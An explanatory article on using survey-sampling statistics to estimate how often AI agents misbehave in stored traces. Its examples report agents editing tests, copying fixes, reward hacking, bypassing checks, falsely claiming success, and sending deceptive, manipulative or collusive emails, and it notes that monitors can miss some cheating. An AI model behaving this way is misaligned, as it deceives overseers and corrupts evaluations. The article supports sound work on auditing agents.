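# How the sampling of traces distorts reported rates of AI agent misbehavior

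## What a reported rate of agent misbehavior measures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, decides on the next step, and continues until it submits an answer or hits a limit. Agents sometimes misbehave by editing the tests meant to check their work, copying an answer they should have worked out, or reporting an unfinished job as finished. Researchers look for this behavior in stored records of agents at work, and usually report it as a percentage of the records they read.

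A reported rate of agent misbehavior depends on which traces the researchers read, and few researchers read a simple random sample. Most instead fix the number of failed attempts in the sample, limit how many attempts can come from any one task, or include equal numbers of programming and customer service traces. Each of these choices can raise or lower the reported rate even when the agents' behavior is the same. Survey statisticians long ago developed methods for handling this problem in samples of households and schools, and those methods also apply to agent traces.

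### Runs, traces and audits

A task is one assignment with a way of scoring the result, such as repairing a bug so that hidden tests pass or rebooking a passenger within an airline's rules. A benchmark is a collection of tasks, and a run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Evaluators usually make several runs of each task, since an agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical exercise with 40 security puzzles and ten runs of each, or 400 runs in total.

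A trace, also called a log, transcript, trajectory or rollout, is the stored record of a run: the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and final score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the score alone leaves out too much. A passing bug fix may be the agent's own work or a patch it copied from the project's version history. An agent gets the same "fail" whether it failed because of a small syntax error or because it deleted a whole branch of the code. Somebody has to read the trace to tell these cases apart.

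To audit an agent's traces, auditors write a rubric listing what conduct counts as a violation. A judge, either a person or another language model, then reads each trace and labels it as misbehavior or not.

Reading traces is slow and expensive. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a test set of 169 traces from research agents, all of which contain cheating (in 128 of them, the researchers planted it). The median trace has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and the median number of cheating commands is one. Some evaluations are far larger. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites runs of 100 million to 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per task and concludes that nobody can review such material by hand.

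Auditors can avoid choosing which traces to read by having a model read all of them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, passed all 1,300 of its runs to a model judge, which gave each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A complete count like this, called a census, does not correct the judge's own mistakes. Auditors take a sample when people do the reading or when running the judge on every trace would cost too much.

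### Population, frame and estimand

The target population is the set of runs that a study is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list of traces from which the auditors draw their sample. The two can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent cheats customers over a year, but it has stored traces only from March and only for customers who agreed to storage. The company can sample those traces perfectly and still be wrong about the year. The glossary of *Statistical Standards*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), calls this coverage error, the difference between a statistic computed on the frame and the same statistic computed on the target population.

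Routine data cleaning can also open such a gap. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs, which is sensible, but if agents misbehave more in runs that crash, the remaining runs will understate the rate. Other sampling frames are narrow on purpose. For *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of how to predict that an agent is about to fail, reviewers read 500 traces, 125 from each of four benchmarks, all from failed runs. That sample suits a study of what happens inside failures, but it cannot yield a rate for all runs because successful runs had no chance of being included.

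An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including its population and its unit of counting. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that every quantitative study should be able to name this quantity in terms that don't depend on a statistical model. In most audits the estimand is a prevalence, the share of units in the target population that show the misbehavior, but auditors do not always specify the units or the population.

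How often an agent misbehaves can depend heavily on the tasks it is given, so a reported rate can't be interpreted without knowing the tasks. One form of misbehavior is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often, or in roughly 30% of runs, and on one RE-Bench task it did so in every run. METR tentatively attributes the difference to the model being able to see the full scoring code on RE-Bench.

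Denominators vary just as much between publishers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a review by the coding company Cursor of 731 runs of one model. Cursor judged that 63% of the *successful* solutions had retrieved a known fix. The share among all 731 runs could be much lower, depending on how many runs succeeded and what the model did in the others. The overview also cites a figure of nearly 2% from the research group Transluce for severe cheating in transcripts of real coding sessions. The two figures don't show that cheating is thirty times rarer outside benchmarks, because they differ in population, in denominator and in how bad the conduct had to be to count.

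### The unit of counting

The choice of unit can change the reported rate even when auditors read every trace. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied simulations in which language models, typically four at a time, each ran a vending-machine business for one simulated year. The models competed for the same customers and could email one another. A model judge, backed by software that checked factual claims against the simulator's records, marked an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The paper reported results per email, per agent-run and per simulation. An agent-run is one model operating one business in one simulation, and is the closest of the three to a run in the usual sense.

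| Unit | Number of units | Units with misalignment | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 2,583 | about 325 | 12.58% |
| Agent-run | 79 | 59 | 74.7% |
| Simulation | 20 | 20 | 100% |

All three rates are correct and come from the same emails and labels. An agent-run counts as misaligned if it contains at least one misaligned email, so each additional email makes it more likely that the run will count. The average agent-run held about 33 emails. If each email independently had a 12.58% chance of being misaligned, about 99% of agent-runs of that length would contain at least one misaligned email. The actual share is 74.7%, so the misaligned emails must be concentrated in some agent-runs, or some agent-runs must contain very few emails. Probably both are true.

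This complicates comparisons between studies that run for different lengths of time. If the simulation ran for two years instead of one and the agents' habits did not change, the agent-run rate could only go up, while the email rate would stay about the same. But the email rate gives more weight to models that send more emails. The 13 models contributed between 21 and 469 emails each, and their individual rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%.

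The right unit depends on the question. Someone building a filter for outgoing messages needs the email rate. But someone about to let an agent run a business for a year would rather know the chance that it makes at least one false claim or price-fixing offer in that time, and would be badly misled by the 12.58% figure.

Li and colleagues also repeated the whole classification with judges from two other model families and got email rates of 11.54% and 10.38%. Changing the judge therefore moved the headline figure by about two percentage points, compared with 62 points for changing the unit from emails to agent-runs.

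### An example archive

The true rate of misbehavior in a real archive is rarely known, so it is hard to tell how far off a sample is. An invented archive, in which every number is made up, avoids this problem. Suppose it holds 10,000 runs in two domains, coding and customer service, and a perfect judge has read all of them.

| Domain | Outcome | Runs | Share that misbehave | Runs that misbehave |
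|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Successful | 6,400 | 2% | 128 |
| Coding | Failed | 1,600 | 15% | 240 |
| Customer service | Successful | 1,200 | 1% | 12 |
| Customer service | Failed | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| All | | 10,000 | 4.2% | 420 |

The target population is these 10,000 runs, the frame lists all of them, and the unit is the run. The estimand is the prevalence of misbehavior, and its true value is 4.2% (420 of 10,000). The example assumes that failed runs misbehave more often. Real agents can show the opposite pattern, since a successful cheat often turns a failure into a pass.

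Now let an auditor who does not know the true rate read 400 traces. The auditor draws at random within whatever groups the design sets up, labels every trace correctly, and reports the raw percentage. Averaged over many such samples, the results are these:

| Design | Misbehaving traces among 400, on average | Raw percentage, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 16.8 | 4.2% |
| 200 successful and 200 failed runs | 27.0 | 6.75% |
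| 200 coding and 200 customer service runs | 14.4 | 3.6% |
| 100 runs from each of the four cells | 23.0 | 5.75% |

The archive has 2,400 failed runs, of which 280 misbehave (11.67%), and 7,600 successful runs, of which 140 misbehave (1.84%). A sample with equal numbers of each gives an average rate of 6.75%, halfway between the two. The rates in the other rows are calculated the same way. An auditor could therefore report anything from 3.6% to 6.75% about the same agents without misreading any traces. Design weights, which count each sampled trace for the number of runs it represents, would make the estimate from every one of these designs average 4.2%, the archive's overall rate.

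### Bias and sampling error

"On average" in that table refers to the expected value of an estimator, which a US Census Bureau standards document defines as its average over all possible samples of the same design. The document defines bias as the difference between that average and the true value. The raw percentage from the half-and-half design has an expected value of 6.75%, so its bias is 2.55 percentage points. The raw percentage from the plain random draw has zero bias.

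Sampling error is the part that comes from which traces happen to be drawn. Simple random samples of 400 traces will contain 16.8 misbehaving traces (4.2%) on average, but one sample may contain 12 (3%) and the next 22 (5.5%). About 95% of such samples will give a rate between roughly 2% and 6%.

A larger sample reduces only the sampling error. If the half-and-half auditor reads 4,000 traces instead of 400, the figures from repeated draws will be much closer together, but they will still center on 6.75%. Anyone who takes a big sample as a mark of quality can therefore be misled, because the larger audit produces a wrong rate with a narrower margin of error.

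Small samples have the opposite problem. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports how often an agent did damage on repeated runs of office tasks, and for many tasks the count was zero in eight runs. The 95% confidence interval for those tasks, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count, is 0 to 36.9%. With zero in sixteen runs, it still reaches 20.6%. An agent that does damage in one run out of ten, on average, has a 43% chance of doing none in eight runs.

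Those eight runs were the only ones, so in one sense the count is a census. But the claim of interest is about what the agent would do on its next attempt, and eight runs are a small sample for estimating that. The same is true of the 1,300 runs of *SWE-Marathon*. Counting every run eliminates sampling error about the archive, but plenty remains in any estimate of the agent's behavior, particularly since the runs cover only 20 tasks.

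### Finding failures and counting them

A plain random draw has no bias, but auditors often want to find kinds of failure, and a sample that is bad for counting failures can be good for finding them. In the example archive, a plain draw of 400 traces includes about 80 from customer service, of which about two show misbehavior. Two cases are too few to describe how customer service agents misbehave. The design with four equal cells yields six misbehaving customer service traces. An auditor who read 400 traces, all from failed runs, would collect about 47 misbehaving traces from the two domains together, against 17 from the plain draw. Those traces would be very useful for a catalog of violations, but the sample's raw rate of 11.67% is nearly three times the true one. The catalog would also lack anything that agents do only when they succeed, and a third of the archive's misbehaving runs are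 successes.

Selective sampling is sound for exploration. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at both passes and fails, extreme scores, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, and oversampling rare categories. They add that this exploration is not rigorous evidence and that a systematic analysis has to follow. Kirgis and colleagues tie the standard of proof to the goal. A handful of confirmed incidents may be enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and the auditor should worry mainly about missing incidents. A claim about how a behavior relates to success or failure needs much more care with both false positives and missed cases.

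The two purposes call for different sample sizes. Mohl and colleagues looked for flaws in benchmarks, such as answers left where an agent could read them. They calculated that about 200 traces would be enough to estimate the rate of a flaw to within five percentage points, provided the true rate was under 10%. To find out how many flaws their automated detector missed, they wanted about 100 confirmed examples, which would require a random sample of about 1,000 traces at a prevalence of 10%. They therefore aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged traces from each benchmark, and corrected for the uneven sampling afterwards.

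METR's work on o3 shows how counting only the cases a search finds can understate the rate of cheating. On RE-Bench, METR first looked at runs with suspiciously high scores. In the three task families where this turned up cheating, its staff then read every run and found far more cases, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores. On HCAST, where most scores are pass or fail, METR used a model to flag suspicious runs. When METR compared the two methods on runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they found five cases between them. The high-score method caught three and the model caught four. Five cases are too few to estimate how much either method misses in general, but they support METR's warning that its figures, including the 0.7% for HCAST, may be significant underestimates.

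## Selection probabilities and design weights

An auditor can oversample failed runs and still report an unbiased estimate of the misbehavior rate for the whole archive. To do this, the auditor needs to know each run's probability of entering the sample and weight each sampled trace by the inverse of that probability.

### Inclusion probability and design weight

The inclusion probability of a run, usually written π, is the chance that its trace enters the sample. The design weight is one divided by that probability. The half-and-half design from the example archive reads a random 200 of the 7,600 successful runs and a random 200 of the 2,400 failed ones. A successful run has a 200/7,600, or 1 in 38, chance of being sampled, so its weight is 38. A failed run has a 1 in 12 chance and a weight of 12. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug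 and Haziza, 2026) describes the weight as the number of population units that a sampled unit stands for. Each sampled successful trace here stands for itself and 37 unread successful ones.

Selection probabilities can differ by any amount, but the auditor must know them, and every run in the frame must have a probability above zero. Dagdoug and Haziza give two common cases where some units have no chance of selection. A web survey misses households without internet, and a cut-off sample deliberately leaves out units above or below some threshold. An audit that skips every trace too long for its judge is a cut-off sample. Weights can't make up for the skipped runs, because no trace in the sample represents them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) has the same requirement for auditors who use records of other agents to estimate how one agent would perform. The records must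 have some chance of containing every situation and action that the agent of interest can reach.

Auditors who don't know each trace's probability of selection sometimes estimate it with a model, but weights based on these estimates can leave most of the selection bias uncorrected. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), such weights removed only 23% to 34% of the gap between a selected sample and the full population.

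At least one study of coding agents already uses design weights. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of what happened in a run a reader can learn from the agent's own reports. They extracted facts from the record of each run, drew a sample of the more important facts within each category, and turned the sampled facts into questions. A question from a category with N eligible facts and n sampled ones got the weight N/n. Model readers answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the reports and 92.7% from the full record. The weights prevent a heavily sampled category from dominating these figures. They can't extend the result to coding tasks in general, because design weights only correct for selection with known probabilities and the 37 tasks were not drawn at random.

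### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The standard way to use these weights comes from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. For a misbehavior rate, let N be the number of runs in the frame, and let yₖ be 1 if run k misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. The estimator adds up the weights of the misbehaving traces in the sample and divides by N:

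estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ yₖ/πₖ, summed over the sampled traces

To see why this is unbiased, let Iₖ be 1 if run k enters the sample and 0 otherwise. The sum can then run over the whole frame, and the average value of Iₖ over all possible samples is πₖ:

estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ Iₖyₖ/πₖ, summed over all N runs

average estimate = (1/N) × Σ πₖyₖ/πₖ = (1/N) × Σ yₖ = true rate

The proof assumes nothing about which runs misbehave. The average would still be right if failed runs misbehaved ten times as often as successful ones, or a tenth as often. But every run must have a nonzero selection probability πₖ, because the formula divides by it.

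Here is one sample from the half-and-half design, in which the judge flagged 27 traces:

| Outcome | Runs in frame | Traces read | Flagged | Weight | Runs that the flagged traces represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 7,600 | 200 | 4 | 38 | 152 |
| Failed | 2,400 | 200 | 23 | 12 | 276 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 27 | | 428 |

The raw rate is 27/400, or 6.75%. The weighted rate is 428/10,000, or 4.28%, which is close to the true 4.2%. It is this close partly by luck, because the standard error is roughly 0.9 percentage points.

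The four flagged successes are 15% of the flagged traces but make up 36% of the weighted total. Relabeling one of them would change the estimate by 0.38 points, while relabeling a flagged failure would change it by 0.12 points. An auditor who can recheck only a few labels should therefore start with the successful runs, even though most of the misbehavior in the sample is among the failures.

Some studies handle uneven sampling with a warning instead of weights. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. They included extra examples of rare flaws in a sample of 1,218 skills and warn that its rates are not population estimates. Readers still need the weights to estimate population rates from this sample.

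Weighted and unweighted rates can differ greatly when the behavior is rare. *AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi et al., 2026) provides a small test set for language models that look for money laundering. The full test has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. The small set keeps all 1,251 and a sample of 2,502 legitimate ones. If a detector flags every transaction, 33.3% of its flags are correct on the small set, but only 0.123% are correct on the full test. Weighting the small set's results recovers the full-test figure. Seven language models did about as well as this detector. After weighting to the full test, the share of their flagged transactions that were illicit was between 0.94 and 1.03 times the detector's.

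### When the weights don't add up

In the worked sample, the weights add up to exactly 10,000 because the auditor fixed the number of runs drawn from each group in advance. Strief and Meeden note in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson* that the weights almost never sum to the population size under the general estimator. Suppose a program instead goes through the archive and keeps each successful run with probability 1/38 and each failed run with probability 1/12. The sample size is then random, and one pass might keep 215 successful runs, 4 of them flagged, and 190 failed runs, 23 of them flagged.

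The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is still 4.28%, since the flagged traces are the same. But applying the formula to the clean traces gives 100.22%, which is impossible for a share of the archive's runs. This happens because the sample is a bit large, so its weights add up to 10,450, while the formula still divides by 10,000.

The Hájek estimator fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights in the sample:

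estimated rate = Σ (yₖ/πₖ) / Σ (1/πₖ), both summed over the sampled traces

The Hájek estimator gives 428/10,450, or 4.10%, for misbehavior and 95.90% for clean runs, which add up to 100%. The estimate is slightly biased because the denominator varies from sample to sample, and the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. *Worth Weighting?* (2017), a paper on survey experiments, shows that this bias shrinks rapidly as the sample grows, and notes that the Hájek estimator often has the smaller mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

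The choice between the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators matters more when the behavior is common. Over repeated samples that the program draws at random from the example archive, both estimates of the misbehavior rate have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. For the share of clean runs, the standard deviation is about 5.5 points with Horvitz–Thompson and still 0.9 with Hájek. An audit of something agents do in most runs, such as leaving a failed attempt out of the final report, should not use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when the sample size is random.

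Strief and Meeden show the same effect in a simulation that drew 500 samples of 50 units from a population of 2,000. When the values were roughly proportional to the inclusion probabilities, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had a slightly lower average error than the rescaled weights, 4.6 against 5.1. They then added 400 to every value in the population, which should not make estimation harder. The Horvitz–Thompson error nearly doubled to 9.0, while the error with rescaled weights stayed at 5.1.

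*Comparing the Horvitz-Thompson estimator and Hajek estimator* (2025), a CRAN guide for users of the statistics language R, summarizes the usual advice, which comes from a 1992 textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman. The Hájek estimator is usually better if the values lie close to their mean, the sample size is not fixed, or the inclusion probabilities have a weak or negative correlation with the values. Horvitz–Thompson can still have better confidence intervals. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compared the two on financial market data and found that Horvitz–Thompson's average error was about twice Hájek's. But in one small Hong Kong sample, Horvitz–Thompson's intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek's.

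The Hájek form is the sensible default for most audits. When the design fixes the group sizes, as in the worked sample, the two forms give the same overall rate. They can differ for a subgroup whose size the design did not fix, such as customer service runs in a sample split only by outcome, and the Hájek form is safer there.

### Post-stratification

Auditors can also adjust the weights after the draw, using post-stratification to correct a sample that is lopsided by chance. Suppose an auditor draws 400 traces at random, which should include about 96 failures, but gets only 80. Ten of the 80 failures and 6 of the 320 successes contain misbehavior, for a raw rate of 4.0%. The archive's index lists 2,400 failures, so the auditor counts each sampled failure as 30 runs instead of 25, and each sampled success as 23.75. The estimate rises to 4.43%.

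Post-stratification uses the same arithmetic as stratified sampling, except that the auditor forms the groups after drawing the sample. It improves precision when misbehavior rates differ between groups. The auditor must know the true size of each group, and each group needs enough sampled traces to estimate its rate. Splitting 400 traces by domain, outcome, model and month would leave many groups with one trace or none. Post-stratification also doesn't correct biased selection *within* a group. If someone picked the 80 failures because they looked interesting, weighting them to represent 2,400 runs gives failures the correct total weight, but interesting failures are still overrepresented among them.

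### Raking

Auditors can use raking when they know the total for each category but not for each combination of categories. Suppose the archive's index lists 8,000 coding runs and 2,000 customer service runs, and separately lists 7,600 successes and 2,400 failures, but does not break down the outcomes by domain. The auditor scales the weights to match the domain totals, then scales them again to match the outcome totals. The second step moves the weighted domain totals slightly off target, so the auditor repeats both steps until the weights match both sets of totals.

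Suppose the 400 traces in the worked sample divide as in the table below. Under the original weights, coding traces stand for 7,640 runs, 360 too few. Two rounds of raking bring every domain and outcome total to within one run of its target.

| Group | Traces read | Design weight | Raked weight | Runs represented after raking | Actual runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, successful | 160 | 38 | 39.5 | 6,326 | 6,400 |
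| Coding, failed | 130 | 12 | 12.9 | 1,674 | 1,600 |
| Customer service, successful | 40 | 38 | 31.9 | 1,274 | 1,200 |
| Customer service, failed | 70 | 12 | 10.4 | 726 | 800 |

The domain and outcome totals are now right, but each of the four combinations is still off by 74 runs because raking takes the relationship between domain and outcome from the sample, where it is slightly off. If the flagged traces are 4 coding successes, 20 coding failures and 3 customer service failures, the estimate moves from 4.28% to 4.47%, a little further from the true rate. Raking tends to reduce error over many samples when the categories are related to the behavior, but it can make any single estimate worse.

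Statisticians often rake household surveys because a census publishes some totals and not others. Evaluators usually have the domain, model, score and date of every run, so they can count the runs in each combination and post-stratify. Raking becomes useful when there are too many combinations for the number of traces.

### Weight trimming

Very large weights make an estimate unstable. An auditor interested mainly in failures might read 380 failed runs and 20 successful ones, which gives each successful run a weight of 380. About seven in ten such samples contain no successful run with misbehavior, and their estimates center on 2.8%. Each successful run with misbehavior adds 3.8 percentage points to the estimate. The average over all samples is the correct 4.2%, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

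Trimming caps the largest weights. Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, do this by raising every inclusion probability below a threshold to that threshold. They find that the gain in precision can outweigh the relatively small bias this introduces.

Whether trimming the weights is worthwhile depends on the cap. In the example with 20 successes, the untrimmed estimate has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. Capping the weights at 100, and dividing by the sum of the capped weights, reduces this to 1.6 points but raises the average estimate to 7.2%, so the added bias far outweighs the reduction in spread. A cap of 300 gives an average of 4.65% and a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which is barely better than no cap. Trimming pulls the estimate back toward the raw rate, whose bias the weights were meant to correct. The auditor would have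 done far better to read more successes from the start.

### Sampling in proportion to a risk score

A trace's outcome is a crude guide to whether it contains misbehavior. If a model has scored every item for risk, auditors can use the scores to set each item's chance of selection. Pinterest does this to estimate the share of each day's views that went to content violating its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for more than a year.

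Violations are rare, so a plain sample would contain very few. Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score, and in production the chance of drawing an item is proportional to

impressions × (risk score + a small floor)

The floor keeps the chance of selection above zero even for items that the safety models rate as harmless. An item with no score yet gets a typical score, such as the day's median. A separate language model then labels the selected items against the written policy. The risk score affects only which items reach this model.

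*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) shows how the sample changes when the score is used in sampling. When Pinterest sampled in proportion to impressions alone, about 80% of the sample had scores below 0.1, and each higher score band had only about 2%. When it sampled in proportion to impressions multiplied by the score, every band had at least 7%, and the top two had about 14% and 16%.

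The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator corrects for unequal selection probabilities by dividing each drawn item's value by its chance of being drawn, then averaging the results. It is designed for sampling with replacement, where the same item can be drawn more than once, and it uses p, the chance of picking an item on a single draw, instead of π, the chance that the item appears in the sample. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* illustrates it with three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in total, and whose chances of being drawn are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Dividing each farm's wheat by its chance gives 36.7, 30 and 50. No single draw gives the right total, but the average over many draws approaches 0.3 × 36.7 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.5 × 50, which is 42.

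Pinterest does the same with impressions. For each draw, it divides the item's impressions by p, adds up the results for violating items, and divides by the sum for all drawn items. Since p is proportional to impressions times score, the impressions cancel, and each draw has a weight inversely proportional to its score (plus the floor). A drawn item with a score of 0.01 counts about fifty times as much as one with a score of 0.5. Pinterest draws without replacement, but the Hansen–Hurwitz formula is still a good approximation because the sample is a tiny part of the population.

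The farm example also shows why a poor score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In the average, each farm's wheat is multiplied by the farm's chance of being drawn and divided by the same chance, so the chance cancels. If the chances were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the average would still be 42, though estimates from individual draws would range from 7.5 to 250.

To test this, Dobi and colleagues took an invented population of 300,000 items and made the risk score progressively worse at separating violating items from harmless ones. They repeated the sampling 500 times, with 10,000 draws per sample. The range of the estimates widened by 27% when the score was moderately worse and by 63% when it was severely worse, but the average stayed within 0.3% of the true value. The range widened because the samples contained fewer violations, which fell from 1.9% of the sample to 0.8%.

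Relying too heavily on the score can make estimates less precise and more biased. In the same simulation, using the plain score narrowed the range by about 46% compared with ignoring it. Raising the score to the fourth power made violations a fifth of the sample, but the range became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a handful of low-score items with very large weights dominated the results. The average estimate was also 7.5% too high, because the estimator is a ratio, like Hájek's, and its usually small bias grows when a few draws carry most of the weight.

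On Pinterest's real data, using the score to draw the sample raised the share of violating items in it by a factor of 6.0 to 11.4, depending on the policy.

Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues reuse the labeled sample to measure experiments that Pinterest cannot afford to label separately. They estimate the violation rate in each score band once for the whole site, then weight those rates by the number of impressions each experiment had in each band. This is post-stratification by score band. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval from this method contained the estimate from direct labeling 92% of the time. The method assumes that a given score corresponds to the same violation rate everywhere, which may not be true. In the paper's example, AI-generated content could be more common among art posts than among home decor posts with the same scores.

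### Risk scores for agent traces

An agent audit could use most of this method. The risk score might come from a cheap monitoring model, a search for edits to test files, or suspicion scores like those from *SWE-Marathon*'s judge. The formula would usually omit impressions, since each run counts once. It would need some equivalent of impressions if the audit were estimating, say, the share of agent working hours that involved misbehavior.

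Suppose a monitor marks 1,000 of the 10,000 runs in the example archive as suspicious, and the auditor makes each of these ten times as likely to come up on any draw as one of the other 9,000. A good monitor catches 300 of the 420 misbehaving runs among its 1,000. A useless one catches 42, the number expected by chance. The auditor draws 400 traces with replacement and applies the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator:

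| Design | Misbehaving traces drawn, on average | Average estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 16.8 | 4.2% | 1.00 points |
| Good monitor | 65.7 | 4.2% | 0.82 points |
| Useless monitor | 16.8 | 4.2% | 1.33 points |

The good monitor nearly quadruples the number of misbehaving traces in the sample, which helps anyone who wants to study them, but it improves the precision of the estimated rate by less than a fifth. Most of the remaining error comes from the 120 misbehaving runs that the monitor missed. A typical sample includes only two or three of them, and each represents 47.5 runs. The useless monitor leaves the estimate correct on average, but the auditor would have had a more precise estimate without it.

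Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in the configurations that Dobi and colleagues describe. Extreme weights are a much bigger problem in an audit of a few hundred traces. Such an audit should favor high-scoring traces less strongly and set a higher minimum selection probability, especially if nobody has tested the monitor on the agent in question.

The judge also needs to be independent of the monitor. Suppose the same language model serves as both and fails to detect some method of cheating. Traces with that kind of cheating get low scores, so the auditor rarely draws them. The weights correct for this undersampling, but they can't correct the error when the model labels one of those traces clean. Pinterest reduces this danger by using separate models for scoring and labeling and by sending some sampled items to human reviewers.

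Reusing rates by score band is riskier for agents than for images. Auditors would label one agent's traces, measure the share of real misbehavior in each band of suspicion scores, and apply those shares to the next agent. But a new model may cheat in ways that the monitor scores differently, so the old rates could be badly wrong without any visible sign. Auditors should label at least a small fresh sample of each new agent's traces.

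Traces also vary far more than images in how long they take to read. *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949) shows how to choose selection probabilities that minimize variance for a fixed budget. An auditor can apply this by giving million-character traces a lower chance of selection than short ones with the same risk score. The sampled long traces then carry larger weights, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as every trace had a nonzero chance of selection.

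## Quotas on successful and failed runs

An outcome quota fixes how many successful and how many failed runs go into a sample. Auditors set one to make sure they read enough failed runs, and they can use design weights afterwards to correct the overall misbehavior rate. An auditor who reports the raw percentage instead will overstate or understate that rate.

### The bias formula

Let f be the share of failed runs in the target population and q their share in the sample. Let a be the misbehavior rate among failed runs and b the rate among successful ones. If the auditor draws at random within each group, then on average:

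raw rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b

true rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the bias:

bias = (q − f) × (a − b)

For the half-and-half sample from the example archive, q is 0.50, f is 0.24, and a is 9.82 percentage points higher than b. The bias is (0.50 − 0.24) × 9.82, or the 2.55 points found earlier.

The bias disappears if the sample has the same share of failures as the full set of runs, or if agents misbehave equally often in successful and failed runs. It can't be larger than the difference between the misbehavior rates of the two groups, because the raw rate and the true rate both lie between them.

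Readers can correct a published rate if they know a, b and f. Most benchmarks publish success rates, so f is usually easy to find. Without a and b, readers can work out only a range, and it may be very wide. Suppose an audit reports 6% from a half-and-half sample, and the agent fails in 20% of its runs. The two group rates must add up to 12%. If all the misbehavior is in failed runs, the true rate is 2.4%. If it is all in successful runs, the true rate is 9.6%.

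### Which runs contain the misbehavior

An agent that edits the tests or copies the answer will often pass, so gamed tests tend to be more common in successful runs. False claims of success are more common in failed runs, since a claim of success is usually true when the run succeeded. The same quota can therefore overstate the rate of one behavior and understate the rate of the other.

Suppose an agent games the tests in 10% of the runs it passes and 1% of the runs it fails. A sample with equal numbers of passed and failed runs gives an average gaming rate of 5.5%, however often the agent passes. If the agent passes one run in five, the true rate is 2.8%, so the sample estimate is almost twice as high. If it passes four runs in five, the true rate is 8.2%, and the estimate is about a third too low.

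Gaming can also end up among the failures if the benchmark catches it. In *SWE-Marathon*, the model judge found that 132 of the 1,300 runs (10.2%) had submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the checks. The benchmark's defenses caught all 132, so none earned any reward. No agent passed more than 30% of its runs, so at least 70% of all runs failed. A sample split evenly between passes and failures would have given a rate between 5.1% and 7.3%, well below the true 10.2%. If the defenses had missed the bypasses, those 132 runs would have counted as passes, and the same sampling would have given more than 12%, even though the agents would have behaved the same way.

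The same project's developers also classified the causes of 526 failed runs and attributed 81 (15.4%) to reward hacking. This rate is higher than 10.2% partly because it excludes successful runs. But it also covers only some of the tasks and counts any sign of cheating, including attempts that never reached the submitted work.

Some studies look only at passing runs, which is a quota with q equal to zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, measures cheating among the solutions that pass the visible tests. One model had a cheating rate of 14% among these solutions on a set of LeetCode problems. If half of that model's solutions had passed the visible tests and the rest had contained no cheating, the rate among all its solutions would have been 7%.

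### Comparisons between agents

Auditors often apply the same quota to every agent, but this can hide a real difference between agents or even reverse it. The table shows three invented agents whose final reports sometimes contain false statements. The last column gives the average result from a sample of half successful and half failed runs.

| Agent | Success rate | False reports among successes | False reports among failures | True rate | Half-and-half rate |
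|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 6% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% | 6% |
| C | 80% | 3% | 11% | 4.6% | 7% |

Agents A and B both have a reported rate of 6%, although B files false reports more than twice as often as A. Agent C has a higher reported rate than B, but its true rate is just over half of B's.

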